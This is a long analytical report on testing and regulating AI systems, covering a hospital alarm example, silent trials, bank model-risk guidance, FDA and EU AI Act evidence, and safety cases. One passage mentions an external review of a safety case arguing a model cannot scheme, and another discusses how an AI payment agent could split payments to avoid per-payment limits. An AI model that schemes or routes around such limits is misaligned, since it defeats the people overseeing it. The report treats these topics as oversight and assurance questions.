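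Human oversight is mainly meant to prevent serious harm, so average scores are not always the right test of it. A doctor who checks 1,000 discharge summaries, removes five fatal dosing errors and introduces 20 trivial mistakes has made the summaries less accurate but much safer. The hospital should therefore count severe errors separately. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined also differed greatly, and AI agents did nearly all the searching and reading for the analysis, while humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. The average is a reason for the hospital to test its own team, but it does not predict how that team will perform.

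A promising alternative to having a person review everything is to divide the work between people and AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where each handled different parts of a task, although this comparison does not prove that the division caused the improvement. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system proposes a set of answers with a guaranteed minimum chance of including the right one. The system decides if the set contains only one answer, and otherwise a person chooses from the set.

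### From simulation to a randomised comparison

The hospital can introduce the alarm in four stages, so that it learns about each problem before many patients are exposed to it.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show that past records cannot | Ethical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with users | Nurses work through realistic cases | How nurses respond, including to planted errors | Nurses should know that the test may include errors |
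| Silent trial | The alarm scores current patients, but nobody acts on the scores | Whether data arrives in time and how often the alarm would ring | Staff do not receive warnings that might help |
| Limited release | Two wards use the alarm, with rules for switching it off | Whether nurses keep responding, and what they stop doing | Patients face a system of unproven benefit |
| Randomised comparison | Chance decides which wards use the alarm | Whether patients do better because of it | It is acceptable only while nobody knows which option is better |

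Simulations can be fairly realistic. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI system made suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient, and the study found signs that doctors relied on it too much. But people in a simulation know someone is watching, so the hospital's 90% response rate is probably higher than it would be on an ordinary night.

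A silent trial can reveal problems that a test on old records misses. Suppose the hospital's database files each blood result under the time a nurse took the sample, not the time the result arrived. The test on past admissions would then have leakage, but a silent trial would not. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists late inputs, missing data and an unmanageable number of alerts among the problems that silent trials can detect. Silent trials cannot show whether the system would change staff decisions, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out.

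The trial also has to be long enough. If the 10,000 admissions represent a year, a two-month silent trial would include about 150 patients who deteriorate, and the margin of error on sensitivity would be 6.5 points. Two months would be enough to find a broken data feed but not to confirm the 79% sensitivity. Live data doesn't correct a poor label either. The model tested in *The silent trial* predicts a kidney blockage, but researchers counted a blockage as present if the patient had surgery, which also depends on what patients and surgeons prefer. A hospital should ask what a provider means by a "silent trial", since *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that the term's meaning varies widely and no formal guidance exists.

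*Transforming sepsis management* raises the ethical difficulty that a silent system may withhold a warning that could have helped a patient. One reply is that patients still receive their usual care, and nobody yet knows whether the warnings do more good than harm. This reply is weaker if a researcher watching the scores live sees a patient about to collapse. The hospital can keep the scores hidden until the trial ends, or agree beforehand that someone will pass on the most extreme ones, though passing them on would make the results somewhat less accurate.

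In a limited release, nurses act on the alarm in actual patient care. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) describe a system that detects diabetic eye disease. It matched specialists on past images but failed in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet connections made it reject images or time out. They also warn that a model can stay accurate while staff stop acting on its alerts, so the hospital has to track staff responses as well as the model's accuracy.

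Fosset and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to pause a model or return to an earlier version. In their example, a sepsis model becomes less reliable for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital switches off alerts for that group, corrects the model, runs it silently for seven days and then turns the alerts back on.

If deaths fall on the two wards, the alarm may not be the reason, because the wards may also have hired more nurses or admitted healthier patients. A randomised comparison addresses this problem, but it should assign whole wards rather than individual patients, because a nurse who looks after patients with and without the alarm would carry habits from one group to the other. In a stepped-wedge trial, all the wards eventually get the alarm, in a random order.

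Such trials need many patients. Suppose 20% of deteriorating patients die and the alarm would reduce this to 17%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the hospital would need about 2,600 deteriorating patients with the alarm and 2,600 without it. Reaching those numbers would take about 58,000 admissions, or nearly six years, and even more because patients on the same ward are not independent. The hospital would have to run the trial with other hospitals. Few developers run such trials. *Transforming sepsis management* reports that prospective trials support fewer than 10% of the AI medical devices approved in the US.

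Fosset and colleagues argue that ordinary randomised trials suit AI badly, because a model may be out of date before the trial ends. They prefer trials that can add new versions while running, and would let low-risk models that have performed well elsewhere go straight to monitored use. The objection is weaker for a locked system like the hospital's alarm, which changes only when the provider updates it.

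### The FCA's AI Live Testing

The FCA, one of the UK's financial regulators, helps with a similar step through its AI Live Testing scheme, which is for firms that want to bring a mature prototype to market soon. *AI Live Testing* (Towers, 2026) describes three phases: discovery, framework validation, and testing of the AI system, including a shared evaluation. The FCA and Advai, a company that tests AI, give firms regulatory and technical support. The scheme covers the whole system in its setting, including its governance and the people in the loop, rather than the model alone.

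The first cohort started in October 2025 with seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. According to Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*, they focused on retail services such as financial advice and help with debts. The FCA (2026) then chose eight firms for a second cohort, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. This cohort began testing in April 2026 and is due to finish by the end of the year. The uses being tested include detecting money laundering and letting AI agents make payments.

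The FCA has not yet published its evaluation of the scheme, which it has promised for the first quarter of 2027. In October 2026, it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice that draws partly on the live tests. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the collection mainly covers the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Because the collection also draws on supervision and other contact with firms, readers cannot tell from it how much the live tests achieved.

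The evaluation would be most useful if it reported how often staff overrode each system and how often they were right to do so. Even then, the results might not apply to other firms. The participating firms volunteered and the FCA selected them, so they are probably better prepared than most.

### When an AI agent acts faster than a person can review

If a bank's AI agent makes 600 payments an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, a single reviewer can check 120 an hour, or a fifth of them. Five reviewers could check them all, but the agent would then work no faster than they do.

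In *The Mills Review*, written for the FCA, Mills (2026) expects people's role in financial services to change. They would move from doing tasks themselves to setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing outcomes, according to TLT's summary, *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that firms had already told the Bank of England that human review was breaking down as AI spread.

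The bank could have a person check a random sample instead, such as 30 of the 600 payments each hour. If 1% of payments are faulty, the reviewer has about a 26% chance of seeing a faulty one in any hour, and a 91% chance over eight hours. By then the agent has made 48 faulty payments. Sampling measures the error rate well, but the reviewer finds most errors only after the money has gone.

A stop button limits the damage only if someone presses it quickly:

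largest possible loss = payments per minute × minutes until the agent stops × limit per payment

An agent that makes ten payments a minute, each limited to £200, can lose at most £3,000 if someone stops it within 90 seconds, but up to £120,000 if nobody notices for an hour. These times run from the first bad payment, so a test that measures only how fast the stop button works leaves out the time it takes someone to notice and will underestimate the loss. An ordinary program can enforce a limit on the hourly total without waiting for anyone to notice. A limit on single payments is not enough, because an agent can split a large payment into small ones.

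People can still approve the riskiest actions, such as payments to a new recipient. But if the agent requests approval too often, they may start approving without reading, much as nurses stop responding to alarms. The bank can test this by planting requests that nobody should approve and counting how many are approved.

How much an agent can do before a person checks its work depends on whether the action can be undone. The hospital could let an agent order blood tests up to a daily limit and have a doctor review the orders the next morning, since an unnecessary test does little harm. A drug can't be taken back once the patient has swallowed it, so a doctor has to approve each prescription first, with enough time to read it.

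## Regulatory evidence: what banks, medical devices and EU high-risk systems must show

The hospital chose its own tests and pass marks, but a regulator may also want evidence about an AI system. Regulators differ in what evidence they ask for, whether they check it before or after launch, and whether organisations must follow their guidance.

| | Main evidence | Who judges it | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
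| US banks | A review of the model's design, a comparison with real outcomes, and monitoring | The bank, though examiners may look later | No |
| UK banks | Much the same, with independent validation and a named senior manager | The bank, though its regulator may look later | The regulator sets expectations, not rules |
| US medical devices | Tests on independent data, results by group, and tests with users | The regulator, usually before sale | The review is, but the guidance on evidence is not |
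| EU high-risk systems | Tests and documents for each duty in the AI Act | The provider or an outside body, before sale | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI in critical infrastructure, under joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies | Tests away from live equipment, and a safe fallback | The operator | No |

### US banks

On 17 April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, which had guided how banks manage their models since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A credit model that rejects creditworthy applicants in one group may cost the bank little, so the bank could rate its model risk as low even if it harms those applicants. Their protection has to come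 from other laws, such as those against discrimination in lending.

How much evidence a bank needs for a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the business, measured for example by the size of the loan portfolio. A model that sets the terms of $5 billion of mortgages is material because of its exposure. A model used on a small portfolio can still be material because of its purpose, for example if the bank needs it to meet a regulatory requirement. For a model that forecasts branch queues, the bank may only need to keep it on a list and watch for changes that would make it matter more.

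The bank should also consider its models together. If a credit model and a fraud model both rely on the same faulty income data, they can fail at the same time, even if each looked acceptable alone.

Validation under SR 26-2 includes a check of conceptual soundness, that is, whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense for its purpose. The regulators accept that examining the theory is not practical for every model, so a bank can instead use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables wanted similar freedom for complex models.

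Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, but 290 do. If defaults were independent, chance would keep the number between about 173 and 227 in 95% of years, so 290 would be strong evidence against the model. But a recession can push many borrowers into default together. The bank has to find out whether the model was wrong from the start or the economy changed, because recalibrating it to a bad year could make it overpredict defaults the following year.

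Ongoing monitoring repeats these checks as products, customers and markets change. For loans, this is slow because the bank must wait months or years to learn who defaults. In the meantime, the bank can watch for distribution shift, such as a sudden rise in applications from self-employed people.

A bank normally validates a model before using it, but SR 26-2, from the Federal Reserve and other regulators, allows exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. If criminals invent a new kind of payment fraud, a bank might start using an unvalidated model that week. It should then tell the people who rely on the model about its limitations and add controls. For example, it could let the model hold suspicious payments for a person to check but not let it close accounts. The exception is sensible when waiting is clearly more dangerous, but SR 26-2 sets no time limit on it, so a bank has to set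 its own if it wants to stop temporary use from lasting for years.

SR 26-2 applies the same principles to vendor models, even if the vendor keeps its code, data or methods secret. The bank should understand the vendor's design, development data and performance, monitor the results, and justify any changes made to suit its business. It can hire outsiders to do the validation. The guidance does not give the bank a right to obtain the information it needs from the vendor.

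None of this is compulsory. According to the guidance, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that regulators may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. Regulators therefore won't criticise a bank merely for skipping a validation step, but they may act if skipping it contributed to an unsafe practice.

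### Generative AI and agents in US banks

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", but covers other AI models, such as a neural network that scores credit. Banks must use their own risk management to decide on suitable controls for the excluded systems. When the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the guidance to the national banks it supervises, in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), it announced that the agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

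Supervisors began scrutinising banks' use of AI before the rules were settled. By June 2026 they were asking about it during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six unnamed people as saying that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

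The most detailed federal response is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners issued on 4 November. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework is mostly relevant to the generative AI and agents that SR 26-2 left out.

The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the possible consequences of failure, how much decision-making the bank has handed over to it, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so in the OCC's example a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach corrects a weakness in SR 26-2, whose definition of a model excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, and so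 could exclude the agent in the example.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank may do under each heading. Before launch, the bank may document what an agent is for, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person has to review or suspend it. Monitoring may cover average performance and also rare events that could cause serious harm. The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. For the bank agent that makes 600 payments an hour, only a human on the loop is practical for most payments.

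Morrison Foerster notes that the framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, so the word "may" is meant literally. But an examiner who has read the framework will probably ask about its controls, and a bank that has none of them will need to explain why.

There is a political dispute over how far examiners can press a bank that has no good answer. Law360 reports in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants federal regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks. The senator is concerned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed as AI increases the risks.

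### UK banks

Supervisory statement SS1/23, from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining model risk.

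Much of this resembles SR 26-2, but the PRA expects a named senior manager to be responsible for the whole framework, so the regulator knows whom to ask if validation of an important model is overdue. SR 26-2 recommends clear responsibilities but lets the bank decide who holds them.

SS1/23 also defines models more broadly, to include those with qualitative outputs. A language model that summarises a loan application for a credit officer can therefore fall within the definition, and the statement does not exclude generative AI. This gives UK banks a framework for these systems, although it was written mainly with statistical models in mind. Firms can still find it hard to follow, as did the 54% of UK firms that had difficulty applying model risk principles to vendors' models.

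British banks have more reason than American banks to treat their regulator's principles as obligations. SS1/23 is a supervisory statement rather than a rule, and a bank can meet the PRA's expectations in its own way. But the PRA has never promised not to criticise a bank for ignoring SS1/23, and it can use its legal powers if weak model management causes the bank to break a rule.

### Medical devices in the US

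The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually assesses the evidence for moderate- and high-risk medical devices before they go on sale. It has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most went through the 510(k) process, in which the provider shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The provider therefore does not have to show that patients do better with the device than without it.

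The US legal definition of a medical device excludes some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. One condition is that they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The case for excluding the hospital's alarm looks weak. Its provider might argue that the screen shows nurses the reading behind every alert, but a nurse who sees "lactate" cannot review how a neural network turned it into a risk score. If the alarm were excluded, the FDA would not examine it, and the hospital's own test might be the only independent one.

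In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on the evidence it would like to see. The guidance will not be binding even when final, and a provider may propose another approach that satisfies the law, but it is much more specific than SR 26-2. The FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the data used to build the model, and suggests that three geographically diverse US sites may be enough. It also recommends that developers have no access to the test data, and that the provider set the success criteria in advance, justify them clinically, and explain why the sample is large enough.

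The provider should also report which version of the model it tested and how that differs from the version it will sell. This lets the FDA check that nobody adjusted the model to fit the test data. If the model is tested against doctors' judgements, the submission should describe the doctors' qualifications, what information they saw, how much they disagreed and how they resolved it.

The hospital's test on 10,000 admissions would not satisfy these recommendations on its own, because all the records came from one hospital. Its purpose, though, is to find out whether the alarm works on this hospital's own wards.

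Results by group are central to the draft. The FDA generally wants them by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and by site and equipment. However, a provider needs enough patients for a statistically reliable result in a subgroup only if it makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, "reasonable numbers" are enough. A submission could therefore include a result like the hospital's for group B, where, with 100 cases, the gap could be anywhere between 1 and 19 percentage points. A provider that advertised equal performance in both groups would need far more cases. This encourages honest advertising, but it also lets a provider avoid the larger study by making no claim.

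The draft also covers the device's users. When a device supports a person's decision, the FDA may want a comparison of users with and without it. For medical images, this is usually a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same kind of scans with and without AI. The provider should also examine whether users receive, understand and correctly apply the information. The hospital's test with 40 nurses was a small version of this.

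The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA made finalising it a second-tier priority in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, then moved it to the top tier for fiscal year 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The draft gives providers a good indication of what reviewers will ask, but the final version may differ.

### Updates after approval

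The FDA's system is designed for devices that change little after approval, but a provider may want to retrain an AI model every year. In a predetermined change control plan, the provider describes in advance which changes it will make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the provider can make those changes without a new application each time.

A plan for the alarm might allow yearly retraining on newer records if sensitivity on a fresh test set stays above a fixed level in every group. An update that fails the test would not be released. The plan would not cover extending the alarm to children, because it allows only retraining for the same patients.

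Congress provided the legal basis for these plans in 2022. The FDA first published final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024) and issued the current version in August 2025. The guidance covers what a plan must include, how the FDA reviews it, and when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The guidance is not binding, but the legal exemption applies only to changes consistent with the plan.

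An accepted plan saves the provider an application, but the hospital still has to test each update on its own records.

Monitoring is a weaker part of the US system. The FDA recognises that AI performance can decline after launch and that pre-launch testing may not control all the risks. Yet it generally does not require a performance monitoring plan for a 510(k) submission, the route most AI devices take. Providers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, but when staff miss a patient's deterioration, they may not realise that an alarm failed to sound.

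The Congressional Research Service reports that some people want a new approach to monitoring AI devices in use, while others think existing law is flexible enough. Congress has told the FDA to report what changes to its powers, if any, it needs for this purpose.

The FDA's approach to generative AI is less developed. As of June 2026, the agency did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, though it had given one patient-facing application a "breakthrough" designation, which is not an authorisation. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper seeking comments on how to assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Unlike the bank regulators, the FDA controls access to the market while it decides, so a provider whose product counts as a device can't treat the lack of specific guidance as permission to sell it.

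### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act makes many of the practices in a test strategy legal duties for providers of high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those that score people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or act as safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity. AI in a medical device is also high-risk if an outside body must assess the device, as would almost certainly be the case for a patient deterioration alarm.

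| Duty | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test against measures and thresholds set in advance |
| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias |
| Transparency | Give deployers instructions that state the system's purpose, limits and accuracy |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
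| Accuracy and robustness | Reach an appropriate level and keep it throughout the system's life |

The EU transparency duty requires a system's instructions to include, where appropriate, its performance for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used. The hospital could therefore ask to see sensitivity in groups A and B before signing the contract. In the US, a vendor selling a credit model can refuse to disclose its results by group, and the bank's only remedy is to buy another product.

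The Act's oversight duty is less demanding than it appears, because it does not set a minimum share of errors that people must catch. The provider must make it possible for people to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard the system's output. The deployer must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The hospital's finding that nurses and the alarm together catch 71% of deteriorating patients is better evidence of oversight than a description of an override button, but the hospital would have to ask for that kind of evidence itself.

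Providers of most stand-alone systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment, assess their own compliance before putting the system on the market. An independent body assesses medical devices of moderate or high risk. Authorities can inspect either kind later, and a large company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fines give providers a strong reason to be careful, but a lender can start using a credit model to reject applicants before anyone outside the provider has checked the evidence.

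These duties do not apply yet. An amending law of 2026, the digital omnibus, delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Systems already on the market by then are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. A hospital that buys an alarm in 2027 may therefore use it for years without the Act's protection, unless the contract requires the same evidence.

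The omnibus also made fairness testing easier. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers had to show that other data, including artificial data, would not work, and they had to protect the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. The new law extends this legal basis, under safeguards, to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. A hospital can now use such data to compare groups A and B itself instead of relying on the provider to do it.

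The delay is largely due to missing standards. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't define that level for a credit model or a ward alarm. Harmonised standards are supposed to add the technical detail. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers, so the authorities would have to show otherwise. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to show for itself that it meets every duty.

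The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025. The two bodies then shortened their procedures in the hope of having the main standards ready by the end of 2026. A published standard creates the presumption of compliance only once the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Providers that start a two-year development project now are therefore working from draft standards.

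### Critical infrastructure

Power stations and waterworks use operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. A wrong output from these computers can open a valve or cut off a town's supply. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published joint principles for using AI in these systems.

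The agencies advise operators to start by asking whether AI is needed, since an established control method may do the job with less risk. Operators should test AI away from live equipment, keep people responsible for decisions that affect safety, and make sure the plant can return to a safe state if the AI fails. The agencies are particularly wary of letting language models make safety decisions. Where possible, operators should send data from the plant to the AI system without giving the system a connection back into the plant's controls.

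A fixed limit helps with pump settings as it does with drug doses. If conventional software blocks any setting above a safe pressure, the operator can test that limit instead of trying to prove that the model will never recommend a dangerous setting.

NIST is working on guidance for the same organisations. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft applying its cybersecurity framework to AI, and in 2026 it proposed a profile of its AI risk framework for critical infrastructure. Both are voluntary, and neither sets a failure rate that a power company must meet. An operator in the EU will have binding duties for AI safety components from December 2027, while an American operator has to choose its own failure-rate threshold for the same product.

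### Do flexible principles leave firms guessing?

American bank regulators have good reason to avoid detailed rules. The same model can be trivial in one bank and dangerous in another, so a fixed list of tests would be excessive for some banks and inadequate for others. Technology also changes faster than regulators can rewrite rules. A 2023 requirement to test chatbots for offensive answers, for example, would not cover the risks of an agent that can make payments. The OCC therefore calls its framework a "living document" and plans to update it regularly.

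Critics reply that a bank still has to know what will satisfy an examiner. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that SR 11-7 did not fit language models but objects to removing it for them without a replacement. Examiners will still ask how the bank tests its agents and who challenges the results. The article adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, though regulators called it guidance. Banks that treated the old guidance as compulsory for 15 years may doubt that the new guidance is nonbinding.

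SR 26-2 states more plainly that a bank won't be criticised for departing from it, so the fear may fade. But a careless bank can use the same freedom to do very little. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still face their risks without definitive guidance. This is true, but careless banks, which most need the reminder, are the least likely to act on it.

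The EU's duties will be law, but until the standards arrive, a provider told that accuracy must be "appropriate" has to guess what is required as much as an American bank does. A precise number would end the guessing but could allow performance to fall. If a regulator required every deterioration alarm to catch 75% of cases, a hospital whose existing chart caught 85% could legally replace it with an alarm that caught only 75%.

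Regulators can specify what evidence an organisation must provide without setting the result it must achieve. They can require test data from outside the development sites, results with margins of error for each relevant group, pass marks written down before the test, and a trial with the people who will use the system. The organisation would still choose the pass marks and have to defend them. The FDA's draft comes closest to this, although it lets providers report results for small subgroups without reaching a reliable conclusion about them.

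Providers can also reduce the remaining guesswork by asking the FDA for feedback on a test plan before they run an expensive study. They may learn, for example, that one hospital's records won't be enough. The FCA's live testing gives a few British firms similar help. Giving this help takes up regulators' time, and they would need more experts to offer it widely. Small providers would benefit most, because a company with ten employees may spend its whole testing budget on the wrong study, while a large bank can afford lawyers who used to be examiners.

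## Acceptable remaining risk: the decision to deploy

The hospital has finished its five tests, and the medical director has to decide whether the risk remaining after tests, fixes and controls is acceptable. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make the same judgement for each hazard and for the system overall. But *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds no specific method for calculating risk in anything from the Act's impact assessment to the European Commission's recent guidelines.

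| What the hospital tested | Pass mark | Result | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall sensitivity | At least 75% | 79% | 76% to 82% | Pass |
| Gap in sensitivity between groups A and B | At most 5 points | 10 points | 1 to 19 points | Not settled |
| Sensitivity with late blood results | At least 70% | 68% | 65% to 71% | Fail |
| Nurses' understanding of alarms | At least 90% | 94% | 91% to 97% | Pass |
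| Patients caught by nurses and alarm together | At least 70% | 71% | 68% to 74% | Narrow pass |

The last result passes only on the measured figure, not on the lower end of its interval.

### Why an average would mislead

The four percentages in the table average 78% and their pass marks average 76%, so judging the alarm by its average would pass it even though it fails when blood results are late. Averaging would also let one result make up for an unrelated one. If nurses' understanding rose from 94% to 100% and the alarm missed another 54 patients when results were late, the average would still be 78%.

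Averaging also counts some evidence twice. The 71% for nurses and alarm together and the 79% both come from the same 710 correct alarms, so a labelling mistake would distort both. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without checking for this kind of dependence.

Some trade-offs between risks are reasonable. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle, "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk can be acceptable if risk has been reduced by at least as much elsewhere. The hospital might accept more false alarms to miss fewer patients, because the same patients face both risks. It is much harder to justify missing more patients in group B on the grounds that the alarm catches more in group A.

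### The assurance case

An assurance case consists of a claim about a system, evidence for the claim, and an argument for why the evidence supports it. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the assurance case a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal beginning of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links their development to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

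A claim that the alarm is safe should be specific enough to check, such as "Version 3 of the alarm, at the tested threshold and with the nurses' rounds unchanged, is acceptably safe for adults on two named wards for three months." The argument for this claim is that the alarm flags enough of the patients who deteriorate, nurses understand the alerts and act on them in time, and no group of patients loses protection it had before.

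The least supported claim is that nurses act in time, because their 90% response rate comes from a simulation. The medical director needs to know this more than any overall score. If nurses respond to 80% of true alarms on ordinary nights, they and the alarm together will catch only 63% of the patients who deteriorate.

Small doubts about each part of a safety case also add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that an AI system would not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components were independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each one (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They found such figures hard to estimate credibly, although trying to could improve the safety case.

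Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies the method to a government system that evaluates bids for contracts. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to write the case after building the system and rely on tests that found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test their planes, but they base their argument for safety mainly on the design. A hospital can't redesign a product it buys, but it can still choose another product or negotiate better terms if it starts its assurance case before signing the contract.

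### Confirmation bias and its remedies

In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had written its safety case without any input from the crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, by the judge who led the inquiry (Haddon-Cave, 2017), describes how officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session. About 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with.

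The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose criticisms Hawkins summarises, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

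Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and involving front-line staff in writing them. Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases. The hospital can still involve its night nurses in writing the document, whichever name it uses.

Another remedy is to require people to argue the other side. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends searching systematically for "defeaters", doubts that could undermine the argument, and describes a "countercase", which argues that the main claim is false. Some doubts contradict a claim directly, such as a record of a nurse ignoring a true alarm. Others only weaken the support for it, such as the fact that nurses knew about the simulation. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording how serious each doubt is and, if someone dismisses it, why. A reviewer can then check whether the team dismissed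 a doubt for a good reason or just because it wanted to launch.

Outside reviewers can find problems that the writers missed. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case for one of its models. They found that the safety case did not define the "severe harm" it was supposed to rule out. It also assumed, with little evidence, that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers' counterexamples included Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release. They could do this review only because Google DeepMind had published its argument.

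These remedies can also go too far, since anyone looking for doubts can always find another. *Assurance 2.0* itself warns against being so cautious that organisations reject good systems. There is also little evidence on how many accidents safety cases prevent. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases against some of the criticism but acknowledge that most safety activities have never been shown to be effective or worth their cost.

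### Three standards for acceptable risk

Suppose the hospital runs the nurses' existing chart on the same 10,000 admissions and finds that it produces about as many false alarms as the AI alarm.

| | Deteriorated | Caught by the chart | Caught by the alarm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 580 (73%) | 640 (80%) | +60 |
| Group B | 100 | 80 (80%) | 70 (70%) | −10 |
| All | 900 | 660 (73%) | 710 (79%) | +50 |

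If these differences are real, replacing the chart with the alarm would help patients on average but harm group B. Whether that is acceptable depends on the standard.

The alarm meets the standard of being better than current practice for all patients together but not for group B, so the hospital has to decide whether the standard applies to every group. Applying it to every group protects minorities, but with enough small groups, one will look worse off by chance. The comparison also probably understates how well the chart works, because nurses were already using it, and some of the patients it flagged early may have recovered and never been recorded as deteriorating.

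**As low as reasonably practicable** (ALARP) is a central standard in British safety law. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, quotes a 1949 court judgment on weighing a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An organisation must take a safety measure unless this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if the sacrifice somewhat outweighs its benefits.

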